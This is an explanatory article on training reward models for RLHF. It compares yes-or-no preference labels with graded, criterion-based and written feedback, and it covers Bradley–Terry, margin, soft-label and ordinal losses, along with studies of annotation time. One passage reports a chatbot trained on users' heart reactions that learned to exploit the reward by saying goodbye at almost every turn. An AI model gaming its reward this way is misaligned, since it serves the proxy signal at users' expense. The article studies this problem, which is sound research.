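# Yes-or-no labels versus structured feedback for training reward models

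## How preference labels train a reward model

A reward model is a machine-learning model that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single score for the answer's quality. It learns to score answers from people's judgments of earlier ones. Developers then use the scores to train a second model, the proposing model, to produce better answers, actions or plans. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and it became widely known through ChatGPT.

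Developers collect preference labels because nobody can write a formula for a good answer. People can recognise one, though, and Lambert (2025) argues in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than producing a good one. Where a computer can check the answer, as in much of mathematics and programming, developers now often train on the result of the check. No such check exists for whether a story is engaging, and Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) give this as a reason to keep collecting human judgments in *HelpSteer3-Preference*. A language model can also judge answers, and the standard recipe in *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) allows labels from human annotators, a prompted language model, or both.

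Most of the judgments are yes or no. A person marks the better of two answers, or marks a single answer as acceptable or unacceptable. According to the survey *Large Language Model Alignment with Complex Feedback* (2026), most large training pipelines still rely mainly on labels with two possible values. Someone who has just read two answers closely usually knows much more than which one is better, and could record some of it at the same time. But the extra detail takes time to record, may contain errors, and may not be usable by the training method.

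### From one comparison to a trained model

Suppose someone in Europe asks a model, "Why is it warmer in summer than in winter?" Answer A explains in two dry sentences that the Earth's axis is tilted, so in summer the northern half of the planet leans towards the Sun, which climbs higher in the sky and stays up longer. Answer B gives the same explanation in four friendly paragraphs, with a comparison to a torch beam on a wall. It also says that the Earth is closest to the Sun in July, which is wrong, because the Earth is farthest from the Sun early that month.

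A person reads two answers to the same prompt and picks the one they prefer. This adds a row to the dataset containing the prompt, the chosen answer and the rejected answer, but not the reason for the choice.

The usual reward model is a language model with a small extra layer that turns its internal state at the end of the answer into a single score. It scores A and B separately, so training needs some rule that connects two scores to one choice. Nearly everyone uses the Bradley–Terry model, which statisticians devised in 1952 for paired comparisons and which also serves to rank sports teams. It gives each answer a positive strength and sets the chance of A winning at A's share of the total strength of the two. If the strength of an answer is *e* raised to the power of its score *r*, this becomes

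$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}} = \sigma(r_A - r_B), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The logistic function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the difference is 1 and the probability that a person prefers A is about 0.73.

Training adjusts the reward model so that the choices people actually made become as probable as possible. For each pair the loss, meaning the quantity that training tries to make small, is

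$$\text{loss} = -\log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$$

The procedure is just logistic regression on score differences, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes it. The table shows the calculation for the summer question, where the person chose A.

| Score of A minus score of B | Probability that a person picks A | Loss | Weight of the correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.27 | 1.31 | 0.73 |
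| 0 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.31 | 0.27 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The last column is one minus the probability, and it determines how strongly the pair affects the reward model. If the model starts by scoring B higher, perhaps because earlier labellers liked long answers, the effect is strong. Once A leads by 3, the pair has almost no effect. The effect is largest when the model ranks the pair the wrong way round, although *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) describes it as largest when the two scores are close.

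A single label of this kind doesn't give the probability that a person would prefer A. If a hundred people judged the pair and 73 picked A, the average loss would be lowest when A scored almost exactly 1 higher than the other answer, so the split in votes would determine the gap. In practice, a pair rarely gets a hundred votes. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) contrasts reward modelling with public chatbot rankings, which used more than 1.7 million comparisons among 130 models. An answer in a reward-model dataset is typically compared with one other answer, once. The reward model therefore has to estimate the gap from other pairs with similar text.

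Sun and colleagues also state the assumptions about labellers that the formula requires. Each answer has a fixed true value. Each labeller perceives that value with some personal error and picks the answer that looks better. The difference between the two errors follows a logistic distribution. (Using a normal distribution instead gives the closely related Thurstone model.) Under these assumptions, people disagree about a pair because the answers are close in value. Some may disagree because they want different things, such as a child who likes the torch and a teacher who cannot accept the July error, but the formula would still give the two answers similar values.

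The score now goes to work on the proposing model. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper on OpenAI's InstructGPT, set the template. Labellers first wrote model answers for the language model to imitate. They then ranked between four and nine answers per prompt, which the developers broke up into pairs to train the reward model. In the third step the proposing model answered fresh prompts, the reward model scored the answers, and reinforcement learning made high-scoring answers more likely. No person reads the answers at this stage. A penalty on the distance from the starting model keeps the proposing model from drifting into odd text that happens to score well:

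$$\text{maximise} \quad \text{average score} \; - \; \beta \times \text{distance from the starting model}$$

The distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities has moved from another, and β sets the strength of the penalty for moving. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) uses the known solution of this problem, in which the ideal proposing model's probability for each answer is the starting model's probability multiplied by *e* raised to the power of the score divided by β, then rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. For the summer question, a score difference of 1 with β at 0.5 multiplies the odds of A over B by *e*², about 7.4. Actual training only approximates that ideal, but the calculation shows that whatever the person noticed about July can reach the proposing model only through that one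 difference in score.

Rafailov and colleagues built direct preference optimisation on this solution to train the proposing model on the preference pairs without a separate reward model. The method rearranges the formula so that β times the logarithm of the ratio of an answer's current probability to its probability at the start of training serves as the answer's score. It then uses these scores in the Bradley–Terry loss.

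### Why only score differences count

Scores of 2 and 1 give a probability of 0.73, and so do 102 and 101, or −5 and −6, so comparisons cannot determine the absolute scores. Rafailov and colleagues state more generally that adding any amount to all the scores for a given prompt, and a different amount for the next prompt, changes neither the predicted preferences nor the ideal proposing model. The InstructGPT developers chose a zero point by shifting the scores so that the answers their labellers had written averaged zero.

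A high score is therefore no evidence that an answer is good. If both answers to the summer question had blamed the seasons on distance from the Sun, the person would still have picked one, and the loss would have pushed its score up relative to the other in the same way. For this reason, *From Approximation to Emergence* recommends testing a reward model on unseen comparisons and on the behaviour it produces, instead of treating its raw scores as measures of quality. Sun and colleagues go further and argue that a reward model only needs to rank answers correctly. That is true when a developer uses the scores to pick the best of several candidates. In the reinforcement-learning step above, the size of the gap between scores also matters, because a gap of 2 would have multiplied the odds by about 55 instead of 7.4.

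### Comparisons and verdicts

The other yes-or-no label marks a single answer as accepted or rejected. It doesn't require a second answer for comparison, so users can provide this label during ordinary use, for example by clicking a thumbs-down button under a chatbot's reply.

Yes-or-no verdicts and comparisons can record different information about the same two answers. If a comparison favors answer A over answer B, a strict reader would accept A and reject B, which agrees with the comparison. A lenient reader might accept both, and the verdicts would then not show the preference for A. If both answers were wrong, rejecting both would record that, but a forced choice between them would not. Some designers of comparison tasks have therefore added an option for pairs in which neither answer is valid.

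Verdicts also allow a different loss. A developer can train the reward model as an ordinary classifier, where an answer with score *r* has the loss −log σ(*r*) if it was accepted and −log(1 − σ(*r*)) if it was rejected. Lambert describes this loss for models that learn to recognise correct solutions. A score of zero now means that acceptance and rejection are equally likely, so adding 100 to every score would make the predictions wrong.

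Verdicts can also train the proposing model with no reward model in between. *KTO* (2024) introduced the best-known method for this, Kahneman–Tversky optimisation, which takes its name from two psychologists who studied how people weigh gains and losses. In the form that *Aligning Diffusion Language Models via Unpaired Preference Optimization* (2025) sets out, the method starts from the logarithm of how much more likely an answer has become since the start of training, and calls this quantity *r*. Training then tries to increase

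$$\lambda_D\,\sigma(\beta(r - z_0)) \text{ for accepted answers}, \qquad \lambda_U\,\sigma(\beta(z_0 - r)) \text{ for rejected ones}$$

Training pushes the scores of accepted answers above a reference point *z*₀ and those of rejected answers below it. The two weights λ let a developer give acceptances and rejections different influence, which helps when one far outnumbers the other.

### The same two answers, labelled five ways

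The person who picked A over B could have recorded the judgment in any of these forms.

| Kind of label | What the person records | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no label | A is better than B | Which answer won |
| Graded preference | A is slightly better than B | How far the July error outweighs the friendlier explanation |
| Criterion ratings | Accuracy: A 5, B 3. Clarity: A 3, B 5 | Which qualities each answer has |
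| Written reason | "B is easier to follow, but the Earth is farthest from the Sun in July" | What is wrong, where it is, and what the truth is |
| Rejection reason | Reject B: *factual error*, from a list that also offers *off topic*, *unclear*, *too long* and *unsafe* | The type of fault, in a form that a program can count |

A yes-or-no label holds at most one bit of information. Every other row can hold more, but none contains everything in the others. The graded preference shows how strongly the person preferred one answer, but not why. The criterion ratings explain the choice in part, but they add up to eight for each answer, so they don't show which one the person preferred without a rule for weighing accuracy against clarity. The written reason is the only entry that mentions July, but a training method has to interpret free text to use it. The rejection reason doesn't require that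 interpretation, but it leaves out the detail. *Factual error* applies to B as a whole, though most of B is correct, and a fault that the list's designers did not foresee has no category. A rejection reason also suits a verdict on one answer better than a comparison, since A can be better than B without B deserving rejection.

Annotators can give several kinds of feedback at once. For *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024), annotators rated each of two answers on a five-point scale for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. They then said whether one answer was slightly better, better or much better than the other, and wrote a justification. The InstructGPT labellers gave each answer an overall mark from 1 to 7 and answered yes or no for a fixed list of features, including hallucination (made-up facts) and failure to follow the instruction. The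 developers used these yes-or-no labels to evaluate models, but trained the reward model on the rankings. In *Learning New Skills after Deployment* (2022), people could mark whether a chatbot that searches the internet had failed at writing the search query or at choosing a document from the results.

In a sixth form, the correction, the person provides a better answer or a better part of one. For B, the person would delete the sentence about July. A correction gives the proposing model something to imitate, which none of the five labels does, but the person has to do some of the writing.

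People make mistakes in all of these forms. Label noise is error that varies unpredictably from one judgment to the next, as when a tired labeller misses the July sentence and picks B, despite having caught a similar slip an hour before. Label bias is error that leans the same way across many judgments, as when labellers regularly favour the longer answer or, in an example from *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), reward a confident tone even where the answer is wrong. More labels of the same kind will average out the noise but not the bias, because the Bradley–Terry loss cannot distinguish a habit that most labellers share from a quality that they want.

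## The case for yes-or-no labels

People who favour yes-or-no labels accept that these labels leave out detail, but they expect many simple labels to train a better reward model than a few detailed ones bought for the same money.

Yes-or-no labels are quick to give. Someone who has read both answers to the summer question can choose A with one click. Labellers also don't have to share a scale. A strict marker might score A at 3 out of 5 and B at 2, and a generous one might score them at 5 and 4, but both would pick A. *Large Language Model Alignment with Complex Feedback* lists labellers' uneven use of scales and their tendency to choose scores near the middle among the main weaknesses of ratings.

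A comparison also fits the Bradley–Terry loss directly, since it needs only a winner and a loser. Sun and colleagues show that developers can instead train an off-the-shelf yes-or-no classifier on the same labels. Developers who collect more detail often discard it before training. Lambert gives the example of Anthropic's early work on chat assistants, where labellers marked preferences on an eight-point scale and the researchers reduced each mark to a winner and a loser. Discarding this detail may lose little useful information, since the same survey found that on the HelpSteer3 data the yes-or-no choice alone held most of the information needed to recover the majority's preference.

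### Comparing against scoring

One argument for asking people to score answers instead of giving yes-or-no labels is that two scores show which answer is rated higher and by how much. If both kinds of judgment are equally noisy, scores can't do worse than comparisons. This follows from the data-processing inequality, a theorem in information theory that processing data can't add information about the thing measured.

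Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014), in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, tested whether scores and comparisons are equally noisy. They set seven tasks on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small jobs for pay, and recruited 100 workers for each. The tasks included judging the ages of people in photographs, the pitch of piano notes and the quality of advertising taglines. The researchers randomly assigned each worker either to give every item a number or to pick the larger or better item in each pair. They then turned the numbers into comparisons and counted the mistakes in both sets.

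*Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2015), a longer version of the work, gives revised figures. Direct comparisons had the lower error in six of the seven tasks. For ages, 13% of direct comparisons were wrong, against 17% of comparisons derived from numbers, and for piano notes the figures were 20% and 29%. Taglines were the exception. They have no right answer, so the researchers measured how often workers disagreed, which was 44% of the time for comparisons and 42% for scores. The advantage of comparisons may therefore not carry over to reward modelling, because judging taglines for originality, clarity and relevance is the task most like judging a chatbot's prose.

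Shah and colleagues conclude that people don't compare two things by scoring each one in their heads and subtracting. *Two-Sample Testing on Ranked Preference Data and the Role of Modeling Assumptions* (2020) reanalysed their data and found that people's direct comparisons and the comparisons derived from their scores differed most clearly on the more subjective tasks.

The comparison workers also finished the age task sooner, in 31 seconds instead of 70. They saved time mainly because each comparison covers two items, so ten photographs needed only five comparisons. A single judgment took roughly as long either way, at about 6.2 seconds for a comparison and 7.0 for an age estimate, and about 13 seconds for both with piano notes.

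How noisy must scoring be before comparing is the better choice? Shah and colleagues consider *d* items with fixed true values and *n* judgments spread evenly over them. They work out the average squared error per item that the best estimation method can guarantee, even for the least favourable set of true values:

$$\text{scores: } \frac{d\,\sigma_{\text{score}}^2}{n} \qquad\quad \text{comparisons: between } 0.0008\,\kappa\,\frac{d\,\sigma_{\text{comp}}^2}{n} \text{ and } \frac{5}{\kappa^2}\,\frac{d\,\sigma_{\text{comp}}^2}{n}$$

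Here σ is the standard deviation of the error in one judgment, and κ is a number below ¼ that shrinks as the items' values spread further apart relative to the comparison noise. Comparisons are certain to win when

$$\sigma_{\text{score}}^2 > \frac{5}{\kappa^2}\,\sigma_{\text{comp}}^2$$

and scores are certain to win when σ²(score) is below 0.0008κ times σ²(comp). Both *d* and *n* cancel, so once there are enough judgments for the formulas to hold, a larger budget doesn't change which method is better. The constants are too loose to use as a practical threshold, though. Since κ is below ¼, 5/κ² is more than 80, and scoring would have to be about nine times as noisy as comparing before the theorem guaranteed a win for comparisons. Equal noise falls in the wide range that the theorem leaves undecided.

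Suppose answer A is worth 1 point more than answer B, and labellers' impressions of the gap vary around 1 with a standard deviation of 1. About 84% of them will pick A. An analyst who knows the standard deviation can estimate the gap from that percentage, with a typical error of 0.15 points for 100 comparisons. If labellers score both answers instead, each pair of scores gives the gap directly, and the analyst takes the average.

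| Standard deviation of the gap between a labeller's two scores | Typical error from 100 pairs of scores | Typical error from 50 pairs of scores | Typical error from 100 comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.15 |
| 1.5 | 0.15 | 0.21 | 0.15 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.28 | 0.15 |

In the first row both methods are equally noisy, and scores win. If turning an impression into a number adds enough error to bring the standard deviation to 1.5, the two methods tie when every labeller scores both answers. But two scores take longer than one choice. If they take twice as long, as they roughly did on Mechanical Turk, the fair comparison is with 50 pairs of scores, and comparisons win once the standard deviation passes about 1.07. (The theorem also counts each score as one judgment, so it matches the 50-pair column.)

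Comparisons measure large gaps poorly. If A were worth 3 points more than B, about 99.9% of labellers would pick it, and a hundred comparisons would most likely include no vote for B. The analyst would know that A was better, but not by how much.

Shah and colleagues also estimated true values from the answers of five workers at a time. For distances between cities, estimates from comparisons had about half the squared error of estimates from scores (0.168 against 0.330), while for counting spelling mistakes the errors were nearly equal. Comparisons ordered the items more accurately in all three tasks where the researchers could check, and order is what matters when a developer uses a reward model to pick the best of several answers. They advise trying both methods on a few items with known answers and measuring the noise before choosing.

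### Single verdicts against paired comparisons

Yes-or-no labels can even be free when they come from users. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model on the heart reactions that users left on messages from Meta's chatbot. This data has no pairs of answers to compare, because a message that one user hearted and a message that another user didn't come from different conversations. A heart may also be a response to something earlier in the conversation.

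To find out how much the lack of pairs matters, the researchers ran a controlled test on a public Anthropic dataset of comparisons for helpfulness. They trained three reward models:

- The first learned from pairs with the usual Bradley–Terry loss.
- The second learned from the same pairs, but with the classifier's loss for single verdicts.
- The third used the classifier's loss on single answers. For each pair, the researchers kept one answer at random and threw the other away. They marked the remaining answer as accepted if it had won and rejected if it had lost.

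All three then predicted which answer people preferred in pairs left out of the training data. The first model was the most accurate, and the third was only 3% less accurate. The gap shrank with more data and was marginal above 100,000 examples.

This is good evidence that a developer with plenty of single verdicts can manage without pairs. It is weaker evidence about real thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, because every verdict in the test came from a comparison, so a good answer counted as rejected if it had lost to a better one. Real users also differ in how strict they are, and most never click. Only about 0.1% of the chatbot's messages received a heart. The test doesn't show whether detailed labels are worth the extra time they take, since all three models learned from yes-or-no labels. Testing that would require another group of labellers to spend the same number of hours on ratings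 or written reasons.

### Labels per hour

How much time a yes-or-no label saves depends heavily on the material and on the feedback that would replace it. He, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *PERSONAJUDGE*, timed professional annotators on 4,200 judgments of short chatbot conversations. Choosing between two replies, with a neutral option, took about 57 seconds on average. The annotators then watched a replay of their own session and explained their reasoning aloud, which took another 4.6 to 5.1 minutes. A typed sentence of explanation would probably take much less time.

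CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans*, found that asking only for a choice between two answers saved little time. Their annotators read a source document, a difficult question and two long answers, and most of the work was in reading these closely enough to have an opinion. The task took 419 seconds when annotators only chose between the answers, and 455 seconds, or 9% more, when they also marked the passages they liked or disliked and ticked reasons for each from a fixed list.

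Measurements of rating time come from small studies of images. In *Modeling Art Evaluations from Comparative Judgments*, Bethi and colleagues (2026) report that five participants took 10.7 seconds to compare two paintings and 27.3 seconds to rate one for beauty and liking. *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (2026) found no significant difference between comparison and rating times among eight participants, who took about 10 seconds to rate how well a caption fitted an image.

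| Material | Label | Seconds | Labels per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short conversations (He and colleagues) | Choice between two replies, or neutral | 57 | 63 |
| | The same, with spoken reasons | 333–365 | 10–11 |
| Long answers with a source document (CH-Wang and colleagues) | Choice between two answers | 419 | 8.6 |
| | The same, with marked passages and ticked reasons | 455 | 7.9 |
| Paintings (Bethi and colleagues) | Comparison | 10.7 | 336 |
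| | Rating | 27.3 | 132 |
| Photographs of people (Shah and colleagues) | Comparison of ages | 6.2 | 580 |
| | Estimate of age | 7.0 | 514 |

In 100 hours of labelling, a developer could collect about 6,300 plain choices between short replies, or about 1,000 with spoken reasons. For long answers, the figures are about 860 plain choices, or 790 with marked passages and ticked reasons. The argument that plain choices save time is therefore strong for short replies but weak for long answers, where leaving out the detail saves only 8% of the time. A reader is also likely to notice most in long answers that take minutes to read.

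Faster labels may also be needed in larger numbers. Bethi and colleagues trained one model on ratings of paintings and others on comparisons derived from those ratings. The comparison models came within 5–10% of the rating model on representational paintings, but only with at least seven comparisons per painting, and they did worse on abstract ones. The need for more labels offset much of the time saved on each one. The researchers estimated that labelling 1,000 paintings would take about 38 hours with five ratings each and about 30 hours with ten comparisons each.

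Comparisons can even take more work than ratings. Comparing two songs requires listening to both, while rating one requires only a single clip. In *CMI-RewardBench* (2026), a dataset of 4,027 music comparisons, annotators played each clip for 22.8 seconds on average, so listening alone limits an annotator to about 79 comparisons an hour. The number of pairs also grows quickly. Five answers to one prompt need five ratings, but they form ten possible pairs. *TaP* (2025), a method for generating preference data with language models as judges, compares every pair of the answers it selects and describes this as a more costly choice made for the sake of precision.

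Prices are harder to compare than times. Shah and colleagues paid 20 cents per completed task in either form, or 4 cents per comparison of ages and 2 cents per estimate, although the comparisons took slightly less time. Commercial data costs far more. Lambert describes a contract of about $500,000, with six weeks of deliveries, as small. Some of that money pays for calibrating the work and for early batches that the developer has to throw away, and a simpler label wouldn't remove those costs.

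### When errors do not average out

The main objection to collecting many yes-or-no labels is that adding more reduces label noise but not label bias. He and colleagues' annotators could have made about six plain choices in the time they took to make one and explain it aloud. If each person picks the better answer 75% of the time and their mistakes are independent, a majority of five people will be right about 90% of the time, so the extra labels do improve accuracy.

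Now suppose that 60% of people pick answer B to the summer question because it is friendly and they don't notice the mistake about July. A majority of five will be right only 32% of the time, and a majority of 101 about 2% of the time. In a reward-model dataset, errors have to cancel across many similar pairs instead of across several votes on one pair, but more labels still won't correct an error that most people make.

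Han and colleagues trained a reward model on a million examples, 100,000 of which had received a heart from users. Users often left a heart as a conversation ended, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to have one. When the researchers gave the reward model the largest weight they tried in training the chatbot, hearts rose by 28%, but the share of messages containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8%. In some conversations the chatbot said goodbye at every turn. The reward model also gave low scores to some justified refusals, because users seldom give a refusal a heart, and it was poor at telling factual answers from false ones.

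Detailed labels would not necessarily have prevented this. A labeller who misses the July mistake will also give B full marks for accuracy. Developers can also correct some biases while keeping the labels simple. To cancel out any habit of picking the first reply, He and colleagues varied the order of the replies between annotators. Han and colleagues checked that their reward model's scores correlated little with length. For refusals, they tried filtering the training data, which barely helped, and then relied on a separate reward model for safety. Each of these measures requires someone to identify the bias first, and a heart under a message doesn't show whether the user liked the advice or the goodbye.

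## The case for recording how strong a preference is

A yes-or-no label records a narrow win and a large one in the same way. Suppose a labeller thinks that answer A to the summer question is slightly better than answer B, and that both are far better than a third answer, which attributes the seasons to the Moon. With yes-or-no labels, the reward model has to estimate the size of these gaps from other pairs, whereas graded preferences record it directly. The labeller has already read both answers, so choosing a grade should add little work.

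Like Anthropic's researchers, Meta's developers collected grades and then discarded them. *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* (Liu, Pan and colleagues, 2024) reports that Meta's labellers for Llama 3 chose among four grades, from "marginally better" to "significantly better". The developers treated the top two grades as the same and threw away every pair with a lower grade. Grades are worth collecting only if a training loss can use them, and researchers have proposed at least four such losses.

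### Four ways to train on a grade

Suppose the labeller marks A "slightly better" than B, and the reward model currently scores A one point higher, so the gap Δ is 1. The plain Bradley–Terry loss, −log σ(Δ), is 0.31, and it would be the same for any other grade that favours A.

Meta's researchers added a margin when they trained Llama 2 in 2023. They subtracted a number *m* from the gap before calculating the loss:

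$$\text{margin loss} = -\log \sigma(\Delta - m)$$

In one of Meta's settings, the margin *m* was 3 for "significantly better", 2 for "better", 1 for "slightly better" and 0 for "negligibly better". For the summer pair, the loss becomes −log σ(0), or 0.69, as if the two answers had equal scores. A needs a larger lead before the loss becomes small. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues, 2025) reports that the margin made the helpfulness reward model more accurate in Meta's tests, especially on pairs that differed clearly.

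For HelpSteer2-Preference, Wang and colleagues moved the number outside the logarithm:

$$\text{weighted loss} = -m \log \sigma(\Delta)$$

Here *m* is 1, 2 or 3. This has the same effect as putting two or three copies of the stronger preferences into the dataset. The summer pair has a weight of 1, so its loss stays at 0.31, but a "much better" pair counts three times as much.

Apple's researchers turned grades into probabilities for the language models they described in 2024. If "slightly better" stands for a 75% chance that A is the better answer, the loss is a mixture of the losses for both possible choices:

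$$\text{soft-label loss} = -p \log \sigma(\Delta) - (1-p)\log \sigma(-\Delta)$$

With *p* at 0.75 and Δ at 1, the loss is 0.56. Training now pushes the gap Δ toward about 1.10, where σ(Δ) equals 0.75.

In all three losses, developers choose the numbers by hand. Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, object that none of the three has a model of how people pick a grade, and that developers must tune the numbers again whenever the scale changes. They use ordinal regression instead, a standard statistical method for ordered categories. It assumes that a labeller perceives the gap Δ with some random error and picks the grade whose range contains the result. Thresholds ζ separate the ranges, and training learns the thresholds together with the scores. For the summer pair,

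$$P(\text{slightly better}) = \sigma(\zeta_2 - \Delta) - \sigma(\zeta_1 - \Delta), \qquad \text{ordinal loss} = -\log P(\text{slightly better})$$

If the learned values of ζ₁ and ζ₂ are currently 0.5 and 2, the probability is 0.73 − 0.38 = 0.35, and the loss is 1.04. Gaps between −0.5 and 0.5 count as a tie. With a single threshold at zero, the method becomes the ordinary Bradley–Terry model.

The five losses are on different scales, so comparing them directly means little. The correction, which is how strongly training changes the gap, is more useful to compare. A positive correction widens the gap and a negative one narrows it.

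| Training on "A is slightly better" | Loss when A leads by 1 | Correction when A leads by 1 | Correction when A leads by 3 | Gap at which training stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain choice | 0.31 | +0.27 | +0.05 | None |
| Margin (*m* = 1) | 0.69 | +0.50 | +0.12 | None |
| Weighted (*m* = 1) | 0.31 | +0.27 | +0.05 | None |
| Soft label (*p* = 0.75) | 0.56 | +0.02 | −0.20 | 1.10 |
| Ordinal (thresholds 0.5 and 2) | 1.04 | +0.11 | −0.66 | 1.25 |

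The margin and weighted losses can only widen the gap between the two responses' scores. A stronger grade increases how hard they push the scores apart, but if A is only slightly preferred and the reward model already scores it ten points above B, neither loss narrows the gap. The soft-label and ordinal losses use the grade as evidence of how large the gap should be, so they narrow it when it is too large.

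Aiming for a fixed gap can make a model's answers worse. *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) illustrates this with a toy problem that has 100 possible actions, where many of the training examples were of low-reward actions. Scores trained on soft labels matched the preferences accurately, but the resulting policy still favoured a low-reward action that was common in the data. Plain training exaggerated the gaps and so moved the policy to better actions. For direct preference optimisation, the paper proposes multiplying the gap by 2*p* − 1 inside the plain loss. This halves the gap for a pair with *p* at 0.75, and a pair with *p* at 0.5 has no effect. A weaker penalty for moving away from the starting model would also have shifted the policy in the toy problem, so the soft-label scores there were accurate but too small relative to the penalty.

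### Learned thresholds against hand-set numbers

Afsharrad and colleagues compared these ways of using grades on data from human labellers. They trained reward models from three small language models (Llama 3.1, Mistral and Zephyr, with 7 or 8 billion parameters) on HelpSteer2 and on HelpSteer3, which both have seven grades from −3 to 3. They tested each reward model on RewardBench and RM-Bench, two collections of answer pairs in which the better answer is known, which gave 12 results for each loss.

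They tried three versions of ordinal regression. The symmetric version forces the thresholds for "B is better" to mirror those for "A is better". Another version learns the two sets of thresholds independently. The all-threshold version drops the probability model and adds a penalty for every threshold that the gap is on the wrong side of. The table shows each method's average over 12 results.

| Loss | Average accuracy | Times best out of 12 |
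|---|---|---|
| Ordinal, symmetric | 71.1% | 7 |
| Weighted | 69.4% | 2 |
| Margin | 69.1% | 1 |
| Ordinal, all-threshold | 68.0% | 1 |
| Ordinal, independent thresholds | 67.6% | 0 |
| Soft label | 66.8% | 1 |

The symmetric version did best overall, but not reliably. Compared with the best of the three older losses in each setting, it ranged from 4.1 percentage points ahead to 3.9 behind, with an average lead of only 0.2 points. A developer who could try all three older losses would therefore have gained almost nothing from the new one. The researchers trained each model only once, so some of the differences may be luck. When they moved some or all of the training labels by one grade, the RewardBench average varied between 80.8% and 84.6% without a clear trend, a spread as wide as most of the leads.

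It makes sense that mirrored thresholds did better than independent ones. Which answer appears first is arbitrary, so "A is slightly better" should correspond to the same size of gap as "B is slightly better". Learning the thresholds for A and B separately means estimating more numbers from the same data.

A reward model that has learned from grades should also be able to predict them. The main text of the paper gives about 55% exact accuracy on HelpSteer3 validation data, with 85% of predictions within one grade. A later table gives 29.7% exact accuracy on a test set of 448 HelpSteer2 pairs, with 72.5% within one grade, so quoting only the HelpSteer3 figures would give too favourable a picture. On the HelpSteer2 training pairs, the same method reached 60.2% exact accuracy, about twice its accuracy on the test set, which suggests that it had partly memorised the grades.

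In Wang and colleagues' data, about 22% of pairs were ties after averaging, and another 33% had a slight preference one way or the other. If the test set has a similar mix, a program that always predicted a tie would be exactly right about 22% of the time and within one grade about 55% of the time. The ordinal model does better than that, but its 29.7% accuracy on exact grades is not far above 22%.

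Afsharrad and colleagues also tested training with an older loss and fitting the thresholds afterwards. The best exact accuracy was 16.1%, and they conclude that thresholds and scores have to be learned together. But all three older losses did worse than the constant guess would have, both on exact grades and within one grade. This suggests the fitted thresholds carried over badly to new pairs, so the test may exaggerate the advantage of learning both together.

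### Grades against plain choices

Every method in those 12 comparisons used the grades, so the comparisons don't show whether grades are worth collecting. Afsharrad and colleagues compared ordinal training with yes-or-no training in only one analysis, using Llama 3.1 and HelpSteer2. On RewardBench, the yes-or-no model ranked 433 pairs wrongly and the ordinal model ranked 282 wrongly, or 35% fewer.

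That is a large improvement, but the count is hard to reconcile with the main results. RewardBench has 2,985 pairs, so 282 errors would mean about 91% accuracy, while the main table gives 84.3% for symmetric ordinal training with the same language model and data. RewardBench's overall figure averages four categories of unequal size, which could explain part of the gap. The paper does not address the discrepancy.

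The researchers also found that when the model scored the worse answer above the better one, the average gap fell by 87%, from 3.83 to 0.50. They conclude that the ordinal model makes mistakes mainly on close calls. However, the two models' scores may be on different scales. Plain training does little to limit the scores, because widening the gap on a correctly ranked pair always lowers the loss. Wang and colleagues' best reward model gave scores from −33.5 to 2.65.

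Ordinal training would have the same problem without an extra restriction. If every gap already falls in the right range, multiplying all the scores and thresholds by the same number above 1 lowers the loss further, and this can go on forever. Afsharrad and colleagues prove this and add a penalty on large thresholds:

$$\text{total loss} = \text{sum of ordinal losses} + \lambda \sum_k \zeta_k^2$$

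The penalty also keeps the scores small, because scores far outside the thresholds would predict the wrong grades. In the HelpSteer3 runs, preferred answers in the evaluation data scored roughly between 0 and 2 and rejected ones between −1 and −2.

Dividing all the plain model's scores by 7.6 would cut its average error by 87% without changing a single ranking. The largest errors shrank by nearly the same factor, from about 20 to 2.5, as they would if only the scale had changed. Some of the improvement is probably real, since a plain model that scores the worse answer 20 points higher gives the wrong choice a probability of practically 1. To separate real improvement from the change of scale, the researchers would have to divide each model's errors by its typical score gap on pairs it ranks correctly. The difference in scale matters less for reinforcement learning than it may seem, because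 a developer can rescale the scores or change the penalty β to compensate.

Wang and colleagues' earlier study is better evidence on whether grades help. They trained a much larger language model, Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters, on the same 6,766 pairs with the plain, margin and weighted losses. Three to five annotators had graded nearly every pair, and the researchers averaged the three most similar grades. They then repeated the training, starting instead from a reward model that had already learned to predict helpfulness ratings.

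| Loss | RewardBench, from scratch | RewardBench, starting from the ratings model |
|---|---|---|
| Plain choice | 91.5 | 92.7 |
| Margin | 91.5 | 93.0 |
| Weighted | 92.7 | 93.7 |

Recording the strength of each preference raised the RewardBench score by about one point with the weighted loss and by almost nothing with the margin loss. Wang and colleagues explain the difference with a "much better" pair that the model ranks correctly with a score gap of 1. The weighted loss is 0.94, but the margin loss is 2.13, which may push the model away from a correct prediction. The two losses performed almost equally in Afsharrad and colleagues' tests, so the weighted loss's advantage may not carry over to other models. Both columns may also be slightly too high because, for every loss, the researchers kept the saved version of the model that scored highest on RewardBench, the same benchmark they report.

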